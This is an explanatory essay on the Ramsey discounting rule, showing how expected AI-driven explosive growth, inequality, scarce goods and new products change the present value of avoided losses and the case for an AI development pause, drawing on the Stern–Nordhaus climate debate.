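# Discounting under the Ramsey rule when AI may cause explosive economic growth

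## What the Ramsey rule says and what it is used for

Discounting a future gain or loss means giving it a smaller value today the later it arrives. Governments do this when they decide whether a railway or a flood defence is worth its cost, and economists do it when they work out how much to spend now on preventing climate damage decades ahead. Many of them get the yearly discount rate from the Ramsey rule, a short formula named after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. The rate rises with economic growth. People who are richer than the present generation will get less out of an extra dollar, so there is less reason to give up a dollar now to leave them one.

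Consumption per person in Western countries has typically grown by about 2 percent a year over the last century. If AI raised that to 10 or 30 percent, people twenty years from now would be so much richer that, by this reasoning, a loss of money to them would hardly count today, even if AI caused it. So the more someone expects AI to enrich people, the less reason they seem to have to pay for protection against the damage AI might do. Whether this odd conclusion is sound depends on the kind of loss and on whether the protection would itself change growth. The way economists derive the rule explains why.

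### Present value

The present value of a future sum is the amount that would be worth as much if received today. *Discounting* (Gollier 2024) uses the example of a benefit of 100 that is certain to arrive in one year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, its present value is 100 divided by 1.05, or 95.24, so a project that pays 100 next year is worth buying at any price below 95.24. If the same 100 arrives in a century, dividing by 1.05 once for each year gives a present value of 0.76. These sums are in money of constant purchasing power, so the discounting does not reflect inflation.

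Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* distinguishes the discount factor from the discount rate. The discount factor is the largest fraction of a unit of consumption that society should give up today to gain one unit at a later date. The discount rate is the yearly speed at which that factor falls. In continuous time, if the rate is a constant r, the factor after t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. (This formula gives 95.12 for Gollier's sum instead of 95.24. The difference is trivial at ordinary rates but widens at high ones.) Because the rate is in the exponent, modest differences in it have large effects over long periods. A dollar received in a hundred years is worth 37 cents today at 1 percent and 5 cents at 3 percent.

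### Deriving the rule

Gollier uses inequality to explain why a dollar that is sure to arrive, and will buy the same goods when it does, should count for less than a dollar today. In a thought experiment adapted from the economist Arthur Okun, a policy would take one dollar from a poor man, John, and give x dollars to a rich man, Croesus, who consumes twice as much. Suppose people who don't know which of the two they will be would accept the policy only if x is at least four. Now let John be someone alive today and Croesus someone alive in 35 years, when an economy growing at 2 percent a year will have doubled. Giving up one dollar today is then acceptable only if it yields at least four dollars in 35 years, which is a return of 4 percent a year. That return is the discount rate, and the argument for it doesn't assume that anyone is impatient.

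A utility function turns the story into algebra. It assigns a level of wellbeing, U(c), to each level of consumption c, and the extra wellbeing from one more unit is marginal utility. Economists mostly use the isoelastic form, also known as CRRA, for constant relative risk aversion:

U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or U(c) = ln c when η = 1

Marginal utility is then c^(−η), where η is the elasticity of marginal utility. When consumption rises by one percent, marginal utility falls by about η percent. This percentage is the same for rich and poor, which is what "isoelastic" means. If η = 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much utility from an extra dollar. If η = 2, they get a quarter as much, which matches the four-to-one answer about John and Croesus.

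The value of η also determines whether wellbeing has an upper limit. It has one if η is above 1. At η = 2, for instance, the function is −1/c, which approaches zero as c grows but never reaches it. If η is 1 or below, wellbeing rises without limit. This difference is barely noticeable at 2 percent growth but becomes important at 30 percent.

The derivation needs one more ingredient, a weight on wellbeing itself. Let wellbeing t years from now count e^(−ρt) times as much as wellbeing today, where ρ is the rate of pure time preference. If ρ is zero, the date makes no difference. Now take a project that costs people today k units of consumption and gives one unit to people at time t. People today consume c_0 and the later people consume c_t. The cost in wellbeing is k × c_0^(−η), and the benefit, after weighting, is e^(−ρt) × c_t^(−η). The project breaks even when the two are equal, that is,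 when

k = e^(−ρt) × (c_t/c_0)^(−η)

This k is the discount factor for consumption. If consumption grows at a constant rate g, then c_t/c_0 = e^(gt), and so

k = e^(−ρt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(ρ + ηg)t)

Set this beside e^(−rt), the factor for a constant discount rate, and the Ramsey rule follows:

r = ρ + ηg

The consumption discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which a marginal unit of consumption loses value the later it arrives. It is the sum of two terms. The first, ρ, is the rate of pure time preference, at which wellbeing counts for less because it comes later. The second, ηg, is the growth term, where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person and η determines how much that growth lowers the value of an extra unit. When consumption per person is shrinking, the growth term is negative, so if ρ is zero, a dollar for the poorer people of the future is worth more than a dollar now.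 Notation varies. Gollier uses γ instead of η, many authors write δ for pure time preference, and Kelleher and Wagner use ρ for the whole consumption discount rate.

Governments have put modest numbers into the formula. According to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), the British government's rate in 2020 for projects of up to 30 years was 3.5 percent after inflation, derived from a version of the rule with an extra term for the risk of catastrophe. Greaves lists the inputs of the 2003 guidance as 1.5 percent for pure time preference, an η of 1 and growth of 2 percent. A French official report of 2005 used no pure time preference, an η of 2 and the same growth rate, which gives 4 percent. The growth term therefore accounts for 2 of the 3.5 percentage points in the British rate and all of the French rate. For any commonly used η, this term is only a few percentage points while g stays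 near 2 percent, but it would be much larger under explosive growth.

An analyst uses the resulting rate, r, as a hurdle. A project that returns more than r is worth the consumption it displaces today, but as Greaves points out, it may still be a poor investment because another project may return more. If the Ramsey rate is 4 percent and capital elsewhere earns 7 percent, a project that earns 5 percent is better than spending the money now but worse than investing it elsewhere. Some governments therefore start from market rates. Gollier traces the 2 percent rate that the United States adopted in 2023, in place of 7 percent, to interest rates and the cost of capital. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, argues that the discount rate has to be derived from economic forecasts and a view of justice between people and generations, rather than taken from market returns or bare moral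 intuition. If so, anyone who changes the growth forecast because of AI also has to change the discount rate.

### Discounting money and discounting wellbeing

Someone who sets ρ at zero holds that curing a headache in 2060 matters as much as curing the same headache today. The same person can consistently discount money at 4 percent a year. Ramsey (1928) distinguished between discounting utility and discounting money in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*. He reasoned that a person who can borrow or lend at interest rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, but may discount utility at a quite different rate, because the marginal utility of money changes as spending rises or falls.

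The growth term therefore reflects how much less good extra money does for richer people. It does not directly apply to harms that hurt the rich as much as the poor, so avoided deaths need a separate argument. The climate economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed partly over ρ, which applies to every kind of harm, and partly over how to weigh money for richer generations.

Even for ordinary goods, the rule simplifies a great deal. It treats "consumption" as a single index of food, housing, clean air and everything else. If one good grows scarcer while the rest become plentiful, its value in units of consumption rises. Gollier corrects for this by subtracting that yearly rise from the discount rate. If the good gets scarce fast enough, the corrected rate is negative. An AI boom that made software almost free but left land as scarce as before would require this correction.

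The standard derivation also treats everyone alive at a given time as equally rich. Greaves doubts that this is safe for climate policy, because today's rich would bear most of the cost and many of the beneficiaries would be poor people in later decades. The wealth gap between the two groups may therefore be much smaller than average growth implies. This doubt applies at least as strongly to AI. If the income from a boom went mostly to the owners of AI companies, a money loss in 2046 might fall on a clerk whose consumption had barely changed in twenty years. Using the average g would discount that loss as if the clerk's consumption had grown at the average rate.

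The derivation also requires that the sums k and 1 be too small to change c_0 and c_t, and that the project not alter the growth path that g describes. The rule therefore applies to small changes along a given path, but not to a decision big enough to change the path, as a halt to AI development might be.

### What Ramsey wrote in 1928

Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. The answer was that the rate of saving, multiplied by the marginal utility of money, should equal the gap between people's current enjoyment and the highest level obtainable, which Ramsey called Bliss. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300, which Ramsey conceded was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

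The figure came out so high partly because Ramsey gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones. Ramsey wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The argument also assumed a constant population, no disasters, and no inventions except those that the accumulation of wealth itself brings about. Ramsey also considered what would happen without that last assumption, which is relevant to current forecasts about AI. Future inventions may raise the level of Bliss, which is a reason to save more, but they will probably also make income easier to obtain, which is a reason to save less. The growth term captures the second effect. Ramsey worried more about wars and earthquakes, which can destroy the savings along with the interest, and thought that a very low interest rate could not adequately account for them.

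Later in the paper, Ramsey did allow for a constant discount rate on utility, ρ, such as about three-quarters of a percent a year, at which enjoyment loses half its value in a century. In the resulting equation, marginal utility falls at the rate r − ρ, where r is the interest that capital earns. With isoelastic utility, marginal utility falls at the rate ηg. Equating the two rates gives r − ρ = ηg, which rearranges to the modern rule, r = ρ + ηg. Ramsey never wrote the rule out, as Beard and Kaczmarek also observe in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. He took the interest rate from the productivity of capital and asked what path of saving was best, whereas a government that applies the rule today starts from a growth forecast and asks what the discount rate should be.

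Economists, including Gollier, still usually credit the formula to the 1928 paper. Cherrier and Duarte trace its later history in *How the "Ramsey formula" came to define time discounting in economics (1950-2000)*. Economists who advised on public investment between the 1940s and the 1960s needed a discount rate, and a few of them looked for it in the theory of optimal growth. In the following decades, the energy crisis made the distant future a more urgent concern. The formula settled into its present role only in the 1990s, when climate modellers were preparing reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. By then it had changed from a condition for optimal saving into a definition of the discount rate. Cherrier and Duarte give Kenneth Arrow much of the credit for its spread. His *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) described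 the rate as partly an expectation about how fast the representative person's income will grow.

Ramsey was not consistent about discounting either. In an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society, he said that the eventual death of everything mattered little because "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) offer several explanations: he changed his mind, he wanted to appear respectable in the journal, or, as the economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggests, he distinguished a private person's discount rate from a public one. Akao's reading fits the texts best, since the talk described Ramsey's personal outlook and the paper was about what a nation should do.

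### The two sides of a pause

Transformative AI is AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt or slowdown in developing or deploying frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Valuing a pause requires weighing the losses it would avoid against the gains it would postpone. The losses range from financial damage, such as the cost of a large cyberattack, to deaths and, at the extreme, human extinction. The gains include higher incomes and better medicine, which a pause would delay until too late for some people.

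The growth term lowers the present value of both future losses and future gains. A dollar of damage or of extra income in a boom year counts for little because people will be rich by then. But the boom as a whole is not a marginal change, because it is the source of g and a pause would change g. The simplest item to value is a small money loss, years away, that a pause would prevent without changing growth.

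## How faster growth shrinks the present value of avoided money losses

Suppose a precaution today would prevent a cyberattack that would otherwise cost its victims $100 in 20 years, at today's prices, without affecting economic growth. How much the precaution is worth today depends on how rich the victims will be by then. The table applies the Ramsey rule with pure time preference (ρ) of 1 percent a year and an elasticity of marginal utility (η) of 1.5.

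| Yearly growth in consumption | Discount rate | Consumption in 20 years, relative to today | Present value of the $100 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1.5 times | $45 |
| 10% | 16% | 7.4 times | $4 |
| 30% | 46% | 403 times | 1 cent |

A precaution that costs $10 is therefore a bargain if consumption grows by 2 percent a year and a waste of money if it grows by 10 percent. Impatience has little to do with this, since pure time preference alone would only reduce the $100 to $82. The rest comes from the victims' wealth. To someone who consumes 403 times as much as people do today, an extra dollar is worth about one eight-thousandth as much. (Growth here compounds continuously, as in the derivation of the rule. If it compounded once a year, 30 percent growth would multiply consumption by 190, and the loss would be worth 3 cents.)

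The discount factor for a loss at a given date depends on consumption today and at that date, but not on the path between them. Steady growth of 10 percent for 20 years multiplies consumption by 7.4, and so does growth of 2 percent for 15 years followed by 34 percent for five years. On either path, a $100 loss in year 20 is worth $4 today. A $100 loss in year 15 is worth $9 today if growth is steady but $55 if the boom comes late, because people will then be only about a third richer than they are now. Expecting an AI boom to begin in 2041 is therefore not in itself a reason to neglect damage in the 2030s.

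### Losses that grow with the economy

Holding the loss at $100 while the economy grows 400-fold is rather artificial, since a richer economy has more for an attack to destroy. The economist Philip Trammell notes in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* that climate models commonly treat damage as a percentage of output. Lasting damage from AI, such as less reliable computer networks, might also reduce consumption by a constant percentage.

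Take a permanent loss of 5 percent of consumption that begins now. In year t the loss is 0.05 × c_0 × e^(gt), and the discount factor is e^(−(ρ + ηg)t). Their product is

0.05 × c_0 × e^(−(ρ + (η − 1)g)t)

Growth enters twice, because it makes the loss bigger and makes each lost dollar matter less. Adding up this expression over all future years gives the present value of the loss, in years of today's consumption:

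0.05 / (ρ + (η − 1)g)

With η at 1.5, the loss has a present value of 2.5 years of today's consumption at 2 percent growth, 0.83 years at 10 percent and 0.31 years at 30 percent. Going from 2 to 30 percent growth thus divides the present value by eight, compared with more than 4,000 for the fixed $100 loss.

When consumption doubles, a 5 percent loss becomes twice as many dollars. If η is 1, each of those dollars matters half as much, so the loss of wellbeing is the same as before. Growth then cancels out, leaving only pure time preference, and a permanent 5 percent loss is worth five years of today's consumption at any growth rate. If η is above 1, the value of each dollar falls faster than the number of dollars lost rises, so growth lowers the present value. Growth raises it if η is below 1. At an η of 0.9, the loss is worth 6.25 years of consumption at 2 percent growth, and at 10 percent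 its present value is infinite because the discounted losses never get any smaller.

When η is above 1, very rich people are already so close to the upper limit of wellbeing that losing 5 percent of their consumption barely reduces their wellbeing. A catastrophe that left them poorer than people are today would be a different case. At 30 percent growth, the choice between an η of 1 and 1.5 hardly matters for a fixed $100 loss, which is worth 20 cents if η is 1 and 1 cent if it is 1.5. For a proportional loss, growth lowers the present value when η is 1.5 but has no effect when η is 1.

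### What η measures and how economists estimate it

Economists use η to describe aversion to risk, to inequality between people, and to uneven consumption over time. If utility is isoelastic and total welfare is a plain sum of utility over people, years and possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability, the curvature of the utility function determines all three. Evidence on each comes from a different kind of behaviour.

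Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, reviewed the British evidence for the Treasury, whose Green Book is the official guide to appraising public projects. Evidence on inequality comes from income tax. If a government taxes people so that everyone gives up the same amount of wellbeing, then

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

Tax rates of 21 percent on a person's whole income and 30 percent on their last pound would imply an η of about 1.5. The actual British tax schedule gives 1.515. Evidence on uneven consumption over time comes from saving. People with a higher η shift less of their spending to later years when interest rates rise, and British data give an η of 1.58. Evidence on risk comes from how much of their wealth people insure at a given price, which gives 2.19.

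Other factors can distort the results of all these methods. Governments also design taxes to raise revenue and win votes, some households can't borrow, and people buy insurance for reasons other than the shape of their utility function. Happiness surveys measure more directly how much less good money does for richer people. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) used six sets of surveys that together covered more than 50 countries. Its estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined figure of 1.26. The method assumes, among other things, that rich and poor people use the happiness scale in the same way.

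In *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2019) pooled their estimates from taxes, saving, insurance and consumer demand, and got an elasticity of 1.5 with a confidence interval that excludes 1. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* used 1, although it cited estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 in June 2026 because they gave more weight to taxes, happiness surveys and expert opinion than to private saving and insurance.

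A single value of η may not capture attitudes to risk, inequality and time. In a survey of more than 3,000 people, Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, found that these attitudes were only weakly correlated. Groom and Maddison found no statistically significant disagreement between their methods, which might suggest that a single value is enough. Both findings can be true, because average aversion to risk may be close to average aversion to inequality even if the most cautious people are not the most egalitarian. Financial markets also give reason to doubt a single value. As Trammell points out, investors give up a great deal of expected return to avoid the risk of shares, as if η were high, yet they save for a future in which they expect to be richer anyway, as if it were low.

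Using one number for everything can also commit people to policies they don't want. Beard and Kaczmarek recount that Nordhaus described η as aversion to inequality between generations and favoured a fairly high value. Stern and his co-author Taylor replied that an η of 3 would justify taking money from a rich person and giving it to someone with a fifth of the resources, even if 99 percent of it were lost in the transfer. They asked whether Nordhaus wanted redistribution on that scale today. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that η should describe only how much less rich people benefit from extra money, and that any further concern for equality belongs in ρ. This would keep η a factual matter, but ρ also applies to harms that wealth does nothing to soften, so it is poorly suited to expressing a concern about who has more money.

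Discounting a money loss that is certain means comparing people today with richer people later. Evidence about how much good money does at different incomes, and about which transfers between incomes people approve of, is therefore more relevant than evidence from insurance, and it supports a range of roughly 1 to 1.5. The table adds a value of 2 and keeps ρ at 1 percent.

| η | $100 loss in 20 years, 2% growth | $100 loss in 20 years, 30% growth | Permanent 5% loss, 2% growth | Permanent 5% loss, 30% growth |
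|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $55 | 20 cents | 5 years of consumption | 5 years of consumption |
| 1.25 | $50 | 5 cents | 3.3 years | 0.59 years |
| 1.5 | $45 | 1 cent | 2.5 years | 0.31 years |
| 2 | $37 | 0.05 cents | 1.7 years | 0.16 years |

We have very little evidence about people hundreds of times richer than today's average. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, notes that 25 years of 30 percent growth would multiply output about a thousandfold, a bigger gap than the one between subsistence and a middle-class life today, and admits to having no idea how people would then weigh variety against quantity. An elasticity that holds between a nurse and a surgeon may not hold across so large a gap. For a fixed loss, this uncertainty makes little difference. If η were 1.5 for the first tenfold rise in consumption and 1 after that, the $100 loss would be worth 6 cents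 at 30 percent growth instead of 1 cent. For a proportional loss, if η fell towards 1, further growth would stop shrinking its present value.

### People the boom leaves behind

The calculations so far assume that the victims grow richer at the average rate. This can greatly understate losses to people whose consumption grows more slowly. Suppose a clerk consumes the average amount today, but the clerk's consumption grows by 2 percent a year while the average grows by 10 percent. A $100 loss to the clerk in 2046 is worth $4 today if we discount it using average growth, but $45 if we use the clerk's own growth.

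The same error can affect losses that fall on everyone. Suppose everyone consumes the same amount today. Consumption then grows by 2 percent a year for nine in ten people, and fast enough for the remaining tenth that the average grows by 10 percent a year. After 20 years, people in that tenth consume about 60 times as much as today. A $100 loss in that year, spread evenly over the population, is worth about $40 today, ten times the value calculated from average growth. If the $100 loss instead took the same percentage of everyone's consumption, the rich tenth would bear about four-fifths of it, and its present value would be about $8.

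Freeman and Groom's remedy is to keep one discount rate for everybody and multiply each group's losses by a welfare weight, which is higher for poorer groups. At their η of 1.25, someone with half the reference income gets a weight of 2.4. They would also let the weights change over time where regional incomes diverge. In 2046 the clerk will have a fifth of average consumption, which gives a weight of 11 at an η of 1.5, and 11 times the $4 is again about $45.

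The method fails if the weights and the discount rate use different reference incomes. The Green Book sets its weights relative to the median income but takes g from average consumption. The mismatch matters little as long as the two rise together. But if the gains from a boom went to a few owners of AI companies, average consumption would rise sharply while the median income barely moved. A clerk on the median income would get a weight of 1 and a discount rate of 16 percent, and the present value of the loss would again be $4. Freeman and Groom ask the Treasury to think carefully about whether to use the mean or the median as the reference, a choice that could change a present value tenfold in such a boom.

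The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to discounting on grounds of equality. Some future people will be no better off than people are now, and he thought it wrong to count them for less merely because they live among others who are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the rich people of the future will be better placed to help their poorer contemporaries than anyone alive today, so it is fair to leave most of that task to them. This answer works only if the rich do help. If a tax on the AI companies' owners reimbursed the clerk, the loss would fall on people who would hardly notice it, and even $4 would be too much. If nobody reimbursed the clerk, $45 would be right. Choosing between the two figures requires forecasting taxes and transfers in 2046 as well as growth.

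### Goods that AI cannot multiply

Gollier's correction applies to goods, such as unspoilt coast, that stay scarce while everything else becomes plentiful. It subtracts the yearly rise in their relative price from the discount rate. Trammell lists other goods that could remain in fixed supply even after machines can do all work, including historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and the human touch.

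Hoel and Sterner (2006), in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, worked out how large the correction should be. They divided what people enjoy into environmental quality, which grows at a rate g_E, and all other consumption, which grows at g_C. The price of environmental quality relative to other goods then rises each year by

p = (g_C − g_E) / σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution. If environmental goods were sold in markets and their relative price rose by 1 percent, people would buy σ percent less of them relative to other goods. A low σ means that other goods are poor substitutes. The net discount rate for an environmental loss valued at today's prices is therefore r − p.

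Hoel and Sterner's main example has the same ρ and η as the cyberattack example. Consumption grows by 2.5 percent a year, the environment stays constant and initially makes up a tenth of the value of everything people enjoy, and σ is 0.5. The price of environmental quality then rises by 5 percent a year. The discount rate starts at 4.9 percent, slightly above the 4.75 percent that the ordinary Ramsey rule gives. Subtracting the price growth from the discount rate leaves a net rate of about −0.1 percent, so losing a wetland in 20 years matters about as much as losing it now.

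In their model, an AI boom that speeds up growth in other goods lowers the net rate when η times σ is below 1, as it is here. Suppose environmental goods worth $100 at today's prices will be lost in 20 years. With their other assumptions unchanged, the present value of that loss is $98 at 2 percent growth, $174 at 10 percent and $256 at 30 percent. Faster growth makes this loss more important, whereas it makes the cyberattack negligible. If σ is 1, the present values are $68, $33 and about $5.50, so faster growth shrinks the loss, though much less than it shrinks a loss of money.

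An analyst can therefore apply the Ramsey rule to scarce goods after first estimating what they will be worth when people lose them. Estimating σ is difficult because most environmental goods have no market price. Freeman and Groom recommend assuming by default that the value of ecosystem services rises as fast as income, which corresponds to a σ of 1 when the supply is constant. They would use other methods to value irreplaceable things. Sterner and Persson, in *An Even Sterner Review*, use rising relative prices to argue that Stern's conclusions about climate policy do not depend on his low discount rate.

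The correction assumes that supply is fixed, and it weakens if supply can grow. Clean water is scarce in many places today, but if AI made energy and desalination plants very cheap, the relative price of water might fall. The correction also doesn't apply to a loss of ordinary consumption, such as the $100 from the cyberattack. When substitutes are poor, Hoel and Sterner's model discounts that loss slightly faster than the ordinary rule does.

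### New products

The growth term also assumes that the value of an extra dollar falls at a steady rate as people get richer. Trammell questions this with the example of a Golden Horde whose only consumption good is horses. An economist there would find that extra horses soon add little to wellbeing, and might conclude that no amount of consumption could make people much happier. But new products have raised the limit on how much consumption can improve wellbeing, so a middle-class American today seems better off than a member of the Horde who has only horses, however many.

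In Trammell's model, total wellbeing is the sum of the wellbeing from each product, and the utility function for each product is isoelastic. People spread their spending evenly over equally priced products, so the value of an extra dollar depends on consumption per product. If the range of products grows at a rate g_N, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + η(g − g_N)

If consumption and the range of products both double, people consume as much of each product as before, and an extra dollar is worth as much as before. If consumption grows by 10 percent a year and the range of products by 8 percent, the discount rate is 4 percent instead of 16 percent. The present value of the $100 loss in 20 years is again $45.

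A new product counts towards g_N only if it does something that more of the old products could not, so a loaf of bread twice the usual size does not count. This makes g_N hard to observe directly, but Trammell suggests inferring it by comparing estimates of η from risk aversion and from saving. Risk aversion reflects how fast marginal utility falls at a given moment, when the range of products is fixed. Saving reflects how fast it falls over time, while new products keep arriving, so it should give a lower estimate of η. The British estimates fit this pattern, with 2.19 from insurance and 1.58 from saving. If new products explained the whole gap, their range would have grown about 28 percent as fast as consumption. They probably explain only part of it. Trammell also mentions expensive habits and the wish to keep up with richer neighbours, and the insurance estimate is itself shaky.

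This reasoning also limits the effect of the objection. An analyst who estimates η from saving behaviour has already allowed for new products appearing at their past pace relative to consumption. A further correction is appropriate only if AI would widen the range of products faster, relative to consumption, than past growth did. An η estimated from taxes or happiness surveys, which compare people at one date, needs the correction even if that pace stays the same.

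Growth statistics are a poor guide to whether AI will do this. Trammell gives the example of an economy in which food production grows by 5 percent a year until someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1 percent a year. Music makes people better off, but measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent as they spend more of their income on it. A boom that brings many new products could likewise show up as modest growth. Measured growth of 30 percent, on the other hand, might consist largely of more copies of what people already have, in which case the ordinary growth term would be about right.

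New products make the most difference to losses that are proportional to consumption. If η is 1.5 and the range of products grows a third as fast as consumption, the growth term in the discount rate equals g. The losses also grow at g, so growth cancels out, as it does when η is 1. A permanent 5 percent loss is then worth five years of today's consumption, whether growth is 2 percent or 30. In the standard model, giving this much weight to a richer future's losses requires an η near 1, which implies less benefit from redistributing money today. Trammell's model is compatible with both concerns, because money does much less good for the rich than for the poor at any one time, while new products keep it useful to later generations.

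## Pure time preference in the Stern–Nordhaus dispute

The present values in the last section assume a pure time preference (ρ) of 1 percent a year, which lies within a range that economists have argued over for decades. The argument reached the newspapers in October 2006, when the British government published Nicholas Stern's report *The Economics of Climate Change*, known as the Stern Review. Stern wanted the world to start spending about 1 percent of its output a year on limiting global warming. The economist William Nordhaus thought governments should begin with modest cuts in emissions and tighten them over time. Both men expected people to keep getting richer whatever happened to the climate, and they disagreed mainly about the discount rate.

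### Two discount rates and two carbon prices

The table gives the main participants' inputs to the Ramsey rule. William Cline, an American economist, had called for strong action as early as 1992. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) guessed at the values most economists would find reasonable and called them a "trio of twos".

| | ρ | η | g | Growth term (ηg) | Discount rate |
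|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, 1992 | 0% | 1.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Stern, 2006 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 4% | 5.5% |
| Weitzman's trio | 2% | 2 | 2% | 4% | 6% |

Climate damage of $1 million a century from now has a present value of about $247,000 at Stern's rate and $4,100 at Nordhaus's. Weitzman reduced the policy question to one calculation. Suppose that giving up 1 percent of output now would avoid a loss of 5 percent of output in a hundred years. Output grows at g and the analyst discounts at r, so the ratio of benefit to cost is

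5 × e^(−100(r − g))

The sacrifice's discounted benefit is 4.5 times its cost under Stern's values, but only about a tenth of its cost under the trio of twos.

Climate economists often sum up their advice as a price per ton of carbon, meaning the present value of all the damage that one more ton emitted today will do. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, compared Stern's price of about $310 with the $13 from DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. At that time, DICE used an η of 1, as Stern did, and a ρ that fell from 3 percent to about 1 percent over three centuries. When Nordhaus changed only ρ, setting it to 0.1 percent, the price in DICE rose to about $150. A slightly more severe worst case raised it to $400, which was higher than Stern's price.

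Nordhaus then revised the model, lowering ρ to 1.5 percent and raising η to 2. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, concluded that Stern's advice depended on combining a near-zero ρ with a particular utility function. The optimal carbon price in DICE for 2015 was about $35 a ton with the revised values and about $360 with Stern's ρ and η. In a third run, Nordhaus kept ρ at 0.1 percent but raised η to 3, so that interest rates in the model matched actual returns on capital. The price was then almost the same as in the first run. An economist who treats all generations equally can therefore still give Nordhaus's advice by placing little enough weight on extra money for richer people.

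### Equal weight for every generation

Stern argues for a low ρ from the same premise as Ramsey, that a person's wellbeing matters just as much in 2106 as in 2006. In his view, the only good reason to give wellbeing in 2106 less weight now is that humanity may be extinct by then, so ρ should equal the yearly risk of extinction. Stern put that risk at 0.1 percent, which implies about a 90 percent chance that humanity survives a century.

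The economist Menahem Yaari worked out the mathematics in 1965. As Dasgupta explains it, if the yearly risk of extinction is constant and people cannot affect it, they can plan as though there were no risk and discount wellbeing at that yearly rate instead.

The condition that nobody can affect the risk is a serious restriction for AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within 20 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 percent a year, five times Stern's figure. But the main purpose of a pause may be to reduce this risk. An analyst who added 0.5 percent to ρ when valuing a pause would discount the future more heavily because of the risk, while ignoring the possibility that the pause would reduce it.

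Dasgupta has little objection to Stern's ρ. A value of 2 percent, common in economics, would give people 35 years from now half the weight of people today, which he finds difficult to justify. He also considers two arguments for discounting later wellbeing. Tjalling Koopmans proved in the 1960s that any ranking of infinite sequences of wellbeing must discount later wellbeing if it meets a few reasonable-looking conditions. But the proof is as compatible with a rate of 0.001 percent as with 3 percent. Kenneth Arrow proposed that each generation should give itself extra weight and treat all later generations alike. Dasgupta thinks this kind of partiality is appropriate in private life but not in officials' decisions. Even if he is wrong, Arrow's proposal is quite different from a constant ρ because the discount doesn't compound. The wellbeing of people born in 2150 would count as much as that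 of people born in 2070.

Weitzman calls it paternalistic for Stern to set ρ near zero on philosophical grounds when people's saving and investment show that they prefer to have things sooner. He argues that economists should distinguish their own preferences from everyone else's. Dasgupta partly agrees. He sees only a fine line between ethical thinking and authoritarian impulses, and would redo the calculation with a higher ρ for any citizen unpersuaded by his reasons for a low one.

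### Matching the returns on capital

Nordhaus starts from the return on other investments, which he put at about 5.5 percent a year after inflation. If cutting emissions returns less than that, people a century from now would be better off inheriting machines and schools instead. The discount rate should therefore equal the return on capital, and an analyst should choose ρ and η so that a model reproduces this return along with observed growth and saving. Dasgupta calls this approach democratic because the numbers come from what people do when they save, educate their children and vote.

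The philosopher John Broome disagreed that it was democratic, because democracy requires debate as well as a record of choices. Dasgupta doubts that taxpayers would see it that way, since they also read the news and argue about it.

A bigger difficulty is that the return on capital is a single number, so it cannot determine both ρ and η in the Ramsey rule. At 2 percent growth, a ρ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2 give a discount rate of 5.5 percent, but so do a ρ of 0.1 percent and an η of 2.7, or a ρ of 3.5 percent and an η of 1. While growth stays at 2 percent, all three pairs give a future money loss the same present value. If growth rises to 10 percent, they give discount rates of 21.5, 27.1 and 13.5 percent, and a $100 loss in 20 years has a present value of $1.36, $0.44 or $6.72. Calibrating a model to past returns therefore does not determine the discount rate in an AI boom.

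Markets also offer more than one return to match. Weitzman gives about 1 percent for short-term US government debt and 7 percent for shares. In principle, the higher rate suits projects that pay off most when the economy does well, and the lower rate suits projects whose payoff is unrelated to the economy. Climate models usually treat damage as a share of output, which points to 7 percent. But Weitzman argues that much of the damage would hit farms, coasts and natural landscapes, which have little connection with progress in computing or medicine. If the correlation between a project's payoff and the economy is one half, his formula gives a rate of 1.7 percent for benefits a century away, close to Stern's. Precautions against AI could warrant a high or a low rate, depending on when they pay off. A defence against cyberattacks that become common only in a boom would pay off when people are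 rich, while a defence against a financial collapse would pay off when they are poor.

Dasgupta adds that market returns leave out the harm that investments do to third parties. A power station can be profitable for its owners while its emissions make the world poorer overall, so the true return on energy-intensive investment might even be negative. Returns on shares in AI companies have the same problem if the companies do not pay for the risks they create. A household's saving for old age also reveals little about what its members think they owe to strangers not yet born, because it moves money between two periods of their own lives.

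Dasgupta also criticises Stern and Cline for taking η from studies of consumer behaviour but ρ from moral philosophers. He calls this "neither good economics nor good philosophy", and credits Nordhaus with at least being consistent. In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, Stern (2014) replied to critics that much of the discussion had overlooked the problems with market information and paid too little attention to how large the damage could be. The size of the damage matters for AI too, because large enough damage would change the growth rate used to calculate the discount rate.

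### How much people would have to save

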